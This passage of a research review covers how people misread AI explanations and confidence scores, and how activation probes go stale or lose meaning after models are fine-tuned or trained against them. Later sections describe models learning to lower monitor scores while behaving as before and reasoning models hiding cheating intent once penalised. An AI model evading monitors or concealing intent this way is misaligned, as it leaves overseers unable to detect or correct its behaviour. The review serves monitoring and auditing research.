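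Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, asked 166 people to compare two explanations of why a system marked a product review as real or fake. One highlighted words in the review, and the other gave reasons in sentences. On a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (sentences much better), the average for trust was 1.22. However, the researchers had told the language model that wrote the sentences to be "convincing" and "trustworthy". Ratings of trust, satisfaction and understandability correlated at 0.95 or higher, so participants were probably giving one overall preference. The study did not test whether the sentences gave the classifier's real reasons.

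### Accepting wrong answers

For an auditor, it matters more whether people act on wrong readings. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave 125 high-school graduates science and maths problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the language model DeepSeek R1. Each participant judged eight answers, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. One group of 25 saw only the answers. Each of the other groups also saw R1's reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), a summary of the trace, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it.

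| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments persuade people whether or not the answer is right, and that only two-sided explanations help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures support a weaker conclusion. Compared with no explanation, the one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by only 3.8 points, and the trace did not raise it at all. Every kind of explanation widened the gap in acceptance between right and wrong answers, and the trace widened it as much as the two-sided arguments did. With about 100 judgements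 of wrong answers per group, the study could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more, so even the 11-point difference between one-sided and two-sided arguments could be due to chance.

Participants said 83% of the time that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning trace. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the argument after R1 had answered. A decoder is also a separate model, and although it receives the target model's activations, it can write a plausible account without having identified the cause. A reader's sense of understanding the target model is therefore poor evidence that the account is right. Participants accepted 86.7% of the answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they didn't, but they judged a smaller share correctly when they found it helpful (55.8%, compared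 with 66.7%).

A larger experiment did find that explanations make people accept more wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with clickable sources. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though the increase was smaller than with explanations. People also relied less on a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did so, so this last result may be partly due to those particular questions.

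*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to comparing text with another kind of reading. In the study, 85 doctors and medical students judged an AI's suggested findings on chest X-rays, and 70% of the suggestions were right. Each participant saw 20 X-rays with no explanation, 20 with a heatmap, 20 with a written explanation and 20 with both. When the suggestion was wrong, participants judged it correctly 6.2 percentage points less often with text than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less often than with both. They also estimated that the version with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the version with text, although every version used the same classifier.

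Averaged over all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly. Text explanations made people more likely to accept a suggestion, which helped when the suggestion was right but the explanation was poor. The danger was greatest when a wrong suggestion came with a comparatively accurate explanation, which made participants 10.1 points more likely to agree than with no explanation. An NLA can produce the same combination by describing the input text correctly and then naming the wrong motive. Heatmaps are less comparable to probe scores, because a heatmap shows a doctor where to look, while a score of 0.9 gives an auditor nothing to inspect.

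Length alone may also increase trust, which matters for NLA explanations that run to several paragraphs. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) summarises experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations raised 301 participants' confidence in a language model's answers but not their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), adding an explanation to an AI's prediction raised average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 without improving accuracy. Explanations don't always raise confidence, however. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), average confidence among about 200 participants was between 5.70 and 5.78 out of 7, whether they saw one of two kinds of explanation or none.

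### Misreading numbers and charts

People can also misjudge a numeric score, even when it is well calibrated. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) asked doctors to diagnose patients from a list of symptoms, then showed them an AI's diagnosis with a well-calibrated confidence between 50% and 95%. Doctors who had first chosen a different diagnosis switched to the AI's wrong one 26% of the time when their trust in the AI was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the AI's correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The study measured trust instead of assigning it, so trust may not have caused these differences. For example, doctors who found the cases hard may have both trusted the AI more and accepted more of its mistakes.

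Other experiments suggest that people make limited use of the confidence they are shown. Palod and colleagues summarise one by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in which confidence scores brought people's trust closer to the AI's real reliability but did not make their decisions more accurate. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an AI's confidence only weakly predicted whether people would switch to its answer, while the quality of the explanation mattered a good deal. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people were more confident in their decisions when the AI was more certain, but only by 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. People can also ignore a number that would help them. Participants in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, yet after seeing its answers they were right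 only 49.8% of the time.

Feature activations are probably harder to interpret than a percentage. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people tried to spot the example that didn't belong in a set of examples for one feature. They succeeded 65% of the time over 56 features, and 78% of the time when the examples came from the feature's strongest activations. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) asked 21 people to work out what image features respond to, and simplified the activations from a scale of 0 to 10 to low, medium and high. Two features still took them 25 minutes on average. Users of the feature browser in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sometimes misjudged a feature because the short snippets displayed left out the words that had activated it.

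Colour shading can also mislead people. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) finds that when shading shows how important each word was to a model, the importance people perceive depends partly on the word's length.

### Hedged wording

A display could express confidence in words, such as "probably" or "I'm not sure, but". *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reviews research on this and reports that words may be easier to understand than percentages, but that people differ widely in what they take "very confident" to mean. Hedges in a language model's answer change how much people rely on it, but the effect depends heavily on the phrasing.

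According to *From Delays to Densities* (2024), hedges usually make an argument seem less sound and its author less credible, but people rate descriptions of medical research as more trustworthy when they contain hedges. A reader who expects uncertainty may take a hedge as a sign of care. A decoder that added "possibly" to every claim could then gain trust without becoming more accurate.

The decoder also shouldn't generate its own hedges, since oracles' self-reported confidence numbers are nearly useless. The hedging word would have to be based on a measured confidence, and the display could show that measurement instead.

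### Readers who can't solve the problem alone

Explanations can still help people judge answers to problems they cannot solve themselves. In Palod and colleagues' study, participants who said they could not solve a problem judged 46.7% of answers correctly without an explanation, 58.9% with the reasoning trace, and 56.7% with the two-sided arguments, but only 51.2% with the one-sided argument.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* reanalyses two earlier experiments and finds a similar pattern. People are poor at recognising deceptive hotel reviews, and explanations of an AI's verdict raised their accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points. When people judged whether a product review was positive, explanations changed their accuracy by only −2 to +1 points, because they added little to what people could already see.

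However, highlighting random words in the hotel reviews also raised accuracy, by 7 points, so most of the benefit may not have come from the content of the explanations. If an AI is right more often than its user, anything that makes the user accept more of its answers will improve accuracy. But the oracles in the secret-word experiments usually gave wrong written answers, so a display that made auditors accept more of those answers would mostly add false beliefs.

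### What to show beside a decoder's text

Nobody seems to have tested the following displays on decoder output, so the support for each comes from the related tasks above.

The easiest thing to add to the display is the agreement rate, meaning the share of the decoder's answers that agree. There is reasonable evidence that displaying a confidence changes people's trust, but only weak evidence that it improves their decisions. The wording probably matters too. Readers may take "70% confident" to mean a 70% chance of being right, whereas "14 of 20 answers named the moon" describes only what the decoder did. If the auditor has labelled cases, the display can also show how often answers with that much agreement were right.

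The evidence is stronger for marking unsupported claims, because Kim and colleagues found that sources and visible contradictions both reduced reliance on wrong answers. An NLA display could link each claim about the input text to the passage that supports it and flag claims that have no such passage. It should also leave contradictions in place, because removing them would remove a useful warning sign. *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026) proposes a related indicator of how much evidence supports a text. Its user study pairs well-supported summaries with a high value and invented ones with zero, so the indicator it tests is never wrong. A real indicator would make mistakes, and readers might take every unflagged claim as confirmed. Claims about the model's motives need a separate label, "not checkable against the text", because Kayser and colleagues' results suggest that nearby true details could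 make these claims more convincing.

The display can also show contrary samples, such as the six answers that did not name the moon. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people accepted wrong answers least often when they saw arguments both for and against an answer, though the evidence is thin. Srinivasan and Thomason found that overreliance fell when people with high trust were shown arguments against the AI's answer, and also when they were forced to pause. Contrary samples may work less well than these arguments, because an answer like "secret" gives the reader no reason to doubt "moon". They are more useful when they name a real alternative.

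These experiments do not directly support withholding low-confidence answers. The reason to withhold them is that the decoder's measured accuracy is much higher among answers that recur. But readers who see only the answers that pass the filter may come to trust the decoder more, and the doctors with high trust accepted about three times as many wrong diagnoses. Readers may also take a blank as evidence that the model has nothing to hide. The display should show that the decoder gave inconsistent answers and let the auditor open them.

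Any of these changes could lead people to accept fewer wrong readings just by making them suspicious of every reading. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) in which several interventions reduced overreliance on a language model without helping people rely on it appropriately. A test of a display must therefore also measure how many correct readings people reject.

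### An experiment to compare text with scores directly

Secret-word models like those Torrielli and colleagues use would make good test material because the right answers are known. Participants would see a proposed word for each model, decide whether to accept it, and earn money for each correct decision. Half of the proposed words would be wrong, and the researchers would tell participants this.

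Each participant would see one of five displays. All five would propose the same words for the same models, so only the presentation would differ:

| Display | Example |
|---|---|
| Word only | "moon" |
| Word and calibrated score | "moon", 0.70 |
| Explanation | An NLA's paragraph that names the moon |
| Explanation and calibrated score | The same paragraph, 0.70 |
| Mismatched explanation | A paragraph about another activation, edited to name the moon |

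Comparing the second and third displays would show whether people accept more wrong readings from text than from a score, which is the main question. The first and fourth would show how much of the difference comes from the text and how much from the score. The mismatched explanation serves the same purpose as the random highlighting in the hotel reviews. If it persuades people as well as the real explanation does, the details make an explanation more persuasive without making it more informative.

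The experiment would need to be larger than Palod and colleagues'. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the acceptance of wrong readings, with an 80% chance of success at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 384 independent judgements per display. Judgements by one person are not independent. If each participant judges ten wrong readings and the correlation between one person's judgements is 0.1, the number needed grows by a factor of

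1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

That makes about 730 judgements, or 73 people per display and 365 in all.

The results should show separately how often participants accept right readings and how often they accept wrong ones. Participants should also rate their trust, so that the study can test whether trust predicts either rate. The results should also compare participants with an ideal reader, as *Explanations are a Means to an End* recommends. Suppose half of the readings have a calibrated score of 0.8 and the other half 0.2. A reader who accepts the first half and rejects the second is right 80% of the time, while one who ignores the scores is right 50% of the time. If participants are right 65% of the time, they have achieved half of the improvement possible with the scores.

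A second task could test whether readers notice a single false detail. Denamganaï has produced fluent versions of NLA explanations in which one, two or four claims are false. Participants would choose between the original and the altered version, with and without the source text. The task should use only original claims that the source text confirms.

At least some participants should audit models for a living. Truss and colleagues found that adding text raised trust most among people who seldom used explanation tools, so an experiment on the general public could overstate the effect on auditors.

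## What happens to calibration when the model is trained further or against a reading

A calibrated score of 0.70 depends on labelled cases from one version of the target model. Developers often train the model further after calibration, to fix faults or suit a customer. Ordinary training can change how the model represents a property, so that an old probe's direction no longer matches it. If the probe's score is part of the training objective, the model can also learn to get low scores while behaving as before. Developers can often repair an outdated probe without new labels, but they need labels to find out whether a low score still means what it used to.

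### Why old probes go stale

The verse probe scored the made-up activation h = (2, −1, 0.5) from the carrot couplet at 0.85. If further training swaps the first two numbers, the activation on the same text becomes h′ = (−1, 2, 0.5). It still contains the same information, but the probe's old weights and constant now give a total of −2.2 and a score of 0.10. The "rabbits" feature falls from 1.6 to 0.1 for the same reason.

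To repair the probe, the developer runs the old and new models on the same unlabelled texts and looks for a matrix A and a vector c that turn new activations back into old ones. They minimise

Σ ‖h − (Ah′ + c)‖²

and the old probe then reads the mapped activation:

p = σ(w·(Ah′ + c) + b)

In the toy example, A swaps the first two numbers back, c is zero, and the score returns to 0.85. The transformation defined by A and c is called an affine map. Fitting it requires a saved copy of the old model but no labeling.

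Dingeto found that in small models, probe performance fell to near chance within 1,500 steps of continued training, although the information remained in the activations. An affine map fitted on paired activations restored performance in all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss, so training had also stretched or skewed the representation.

A stale probe can be badly miscalibrated because its scores may stay extreme. Suppose half the cases in a balanced set still score 0.9 and half score 0.1, but the property is now present in 50% of each group. The ECE is then 0.4. Platt scaling would bring it close to zero by moving every score to about 0.5. Realignment can also restore the ranking.

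Realignment can't help if training has removed the information. In another of Dingeto's experiments, training pulled the target model's activations towards their own reconstructions. Newly trained probes were then less accurate too, but the model predicted text as well as before, so monitoring only its ordinary performance would not have revealed the loss.

### Which updates damage probes in larger models

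Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested old probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B after the models were updated by quantization or LoRA fine-tuning. Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision so that it needs fewer computing resources to run. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

Quantization did little damage to the probes. Their AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 1.9% of 840 tests and never dropped below 0.70. After LoRA fine-tuning, it fell by at least 0.05 in 43% of tests, and in 54% when the fine-tuned model was also quantized. About one probe in seven ended up with an AUROC below 0.70.

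The damage also depended on the property. The table covers all the updates, including quantization.

| What the probe detects | Median AUROC before | Median change in AUROC | Median change in detection at 1% false positives | Tests where AUROC fell by 0.05 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −7 points | 57% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10 points | 36% |
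| High-stakes requests | 0.983 | −0.014 | −12 points | 21% |
| Unsafe requests among safe ones that resemble them | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3 points | 8% |

For high-stakes requests, the ranking hardly changed, but detection at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 12 points. A developer who checked only the AUROC would miss this drop. Its size is uncertain because most of the test sets had about 150 harmless cases, so the threshold depended on the one or two harmless cases that scored highest. These detection rates also assume the threshold is reset after the update to give 1% false positives. The old threshold could give a very different false-positive rate.

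Duan's 2,520 tests are weaker evidence than 2,520 independent tests would be, because they reuse the same few fine-tuned models across six layers and five versions of each probe, and merging the LoRA weights into the model gave almost the same failures as keeping them separate. Apart from a small check with other random seeds, the fine-tuning results come from only four sets of added weights per model. The difference between quantization and fine-tuning is large enough to hold despite this, but the percentages could be quite different with other training data.

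The repair also worked on these models. Of the 216 combinations that Duan examined for repair, 111 had a stale probe, and realignment without labels repaired all 111. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered half the lost AUROC, which is a lenient standard, but the typical recovery was nearly complete. For example, probes for personal information returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Maps fitted on wrongly paired activations made the probes worse, so the repair depended on matching the two models' activations. These results all measure ranking, so a developer would still need labelled cases to check the probabilities.

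Duan also trained a predictor to pick out the probes most likely to fail, using only information available before testing the updated model. When only 30% of the probes could be rechecked, it found up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives did. On a model outside its training data, it was barely better than a table of past averages, so it can help decide which probes to recheck first but can't replace rechecking.

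### When a low score stops meaning the same thing

Training on the score itself creates a different problem. Suppose 100 of an auditor's 1,000 transcripts are bad. The probe scores 100 transcripts high and 900 low, and 18 of the 900 are bad, so a transcript with a low score has a 2% chance of being bad.

The developer now trains the model to get lower scores, and 60 transcripts move from the high group to the low group. The table compares two explanations. In one, these transcripts are as bad as before and only their scores have changed. In the other, the model has stopped the bad behaviour in those cases.

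| | Before training | Only the scores changed | The behaviour changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-scoring transcripts | 100 | 40 | 40 |
| Bad among the high-scoring | 82 (82%) | 22 (55%) | 22 (55%) |
| Low-scoring transcripts | 900 | 960 | 960 |
| Bad among the low-scoring | 18 (2.0%) | 78 (8.1%) | 18 (1.9%) |
| Share of bad transcripts detected | 82% | 22% | 55% |
| Share of harmless transcripts flagged | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.9% |

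If only the scores changed, a low score now means an 8% chance of a bad transcript. But the number of alarms and the share of them that are correct are the same under both explanations. The false-positive rate hardly differs, so a threshold test that uses only harmless cases would pass under both. To tell the two apart, the auditor has to label some low-scoring transcripts. A random sample of 100 would contain about eight bad ones if only the scores changed, and about two if the behaviour changed. If bad transcripts were a hundred times rarer, the auditor would need about 10,000 labels to see the same difference.

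Recalibration can correct the probabilities, by reporting 8% for the low group and 55% for the high group, but it can't restore the probe's ability to separate bad transcripts from the rest. With only two possible scores, the AUROC falls from 0.90 to 0.60 if only the scores changed. If the behaviour changed instead, it falls to 0.77, because the bad transcripts that remain are disproportionately ones the probe was already missing. A lower AUROC after training therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned to avoid detection.

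Gupta and Jenner (2025) found in *RL-Obfuscation* that training a model against activation monitors can reduce detection, and that some monitor designs withstand this training better than others.

Written reasoning provides an analogy. Reasoning models often state openly that they plan to cheat on a task, so another language model can catch them by reading their reasoning. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising such thoughts doesn't stop most of the misbehaviour and makes the models hide their intent. Counting only the stated plans would then overestimate the improvement. The penalty acts on text, so this is not direct evidence about probes, but reasoning that mentions no cheating is like the low-scoring group in the table, and it is weaker evidence of good behaviour after such training.

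Google's safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model includes a policy for avoiding this, according to *Gemini 4 Argon*, a review by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. Google uses what its monitors find to fix flaws in training environments, but avoids using the monitors' outputs as a training signal.

### Does a probe stay predictive when it supplies the training signal?

Some researchers train models on probe scores, hoping to change what a model represents as well as what it writes. Earlier work used the scores as rewards, penalties or labels for preferred answers. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes the results as mixed, depending on the quality of the detector, the training algorithm and how far the model was allowed to change.

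The paper's experiments put the probe score directly into the loss, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. The researchers used this loss to reduce harmfulness in two models that already complied with harmful requests, Mistral 7B and a version of Llama 3 8B with its refusals removed. When they kept the probe fixed, its loss fell to zero, meaning it scored every part of the responses as clearly harmless. But the average harmfulness of the responses stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the probe's low score had become almost meaningless. A newly fitted probe could still recognise harmfulness, so the information had not disappeared.

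The results were better when the researchers kept updating the probe on labelled examples as the model changed, and harmfulness fell substantially. In a separate experiment on Qwen3-14B, honesty under pressure rose from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe. The researchers seem to have chosen the best checkpoints using the same 100 test prompts, so these gains are probably somewhat overstated.

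Newly fitted linear probes were still predictive after this training. Their AUROC for harmfulness was 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 on the original models. For dishonesty it was 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99. With 250 test cases per class, the small differences could be due to chance.

The researchers present this as evidence against never training on interpretability signals, a rule Mowshowitz has argued for. It shows that such training doesn't always destroy the information probes rely on. But the main test used held-out examples from the dataset that supplied the probes' training data, not responses written by the newly trained model. A model could represent harmfulness less clearly in its own responses than in those examples. The experiments also used fairly light fine-tuning on small models, and the researchers leave open what stronger training would do.

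The behaviour didn't always improve as intended either. The trained Llama model answered a request for a bomb tutorial with a chicken recipe for a "bomb dish", and many of Mistral's responses became garbled. A probe may score such responses as harmless, just as it would a sensible refusal, so the developer also has to read them.

Even successful training makes it necessary to recalibrate the scores, because it changes the base rate. Suppose the share of bad transcripts falls from 10% to 4%, while the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. A score that used to mean a 90% chance of a bad transcript now means a 77% chance.

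### Re-validating a reading after training

Duan recommends rechecking probes after any fine-tuning and spot-checking them after quantization. Even short training runs warrant a recheck. When Dingeto trained a small model to keep certain words easy to read and then fine-tuned it without that objective, the words became harder to read within a few hundred steps.

1. **Collect fresh labels.** If the property belongs to the input text, such as whether a request is harmful, the old labels remain valid and the developer can run the same texts through the new model. If it concerns the model's behaviour, someone has to label new responses, because the new model may answer the same prompt differently. The sample must include randomly chosen low-scoring cases. Labelling only the alarms can't reveal what the probe has started to miss.

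2. **Fit a new probe.** The developer trains it on the new model's activations and compares it with the old probe on the same held-out cases. If only the new probe works, the representation has probably moved, and the developer can realign the old one or replace it. If neither works, the information may be gone or in a form that a linear probe can't read. Realigning the old probe is unlikely to help then, and the auditor needs other evidence, such as tests of the model's behaviour.

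3. **Use a reader kept out of training.** A probe that supplied the training signal can't show whether training worked. In one of Dingeto's runs, predictors trained alongside the model reached a low loss on 512 rare words by always answering "absent", while an independent probe could not read the words at all. The held-out reader should differ in design and training data from the one used in training, so that it is less likely to share its errors. It also stops being held out once the developer uses its results to choose between training runs, since picking the run with the fewest alarms rewards low scores too.

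4. **Set new probabilities and thresholds.** The developer refits the rescaling on part of the fresh labels, corrects it for the new base rate, and certifies the threshold again on harmless cases from the new model. A separate set of bad cases is needed to measure detection, which can collapse while the false-positive rate stays the same.

An SAE feature or a decoder needs the same recheck, because both were fitted to the old model's activations. Realignment might also help, since it changes the activation before any tool reads it, but Duan tested it only on probes. For an SAE feature, the developer can use fresh labels to measure precision again in each activation range. For a decoder, the developer can ask again about facts with known answers and compare how often the answers are right at each level of agreement. This doesn't check claims about a motive that nobody can label, even if the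 decoder recovers the facts well.
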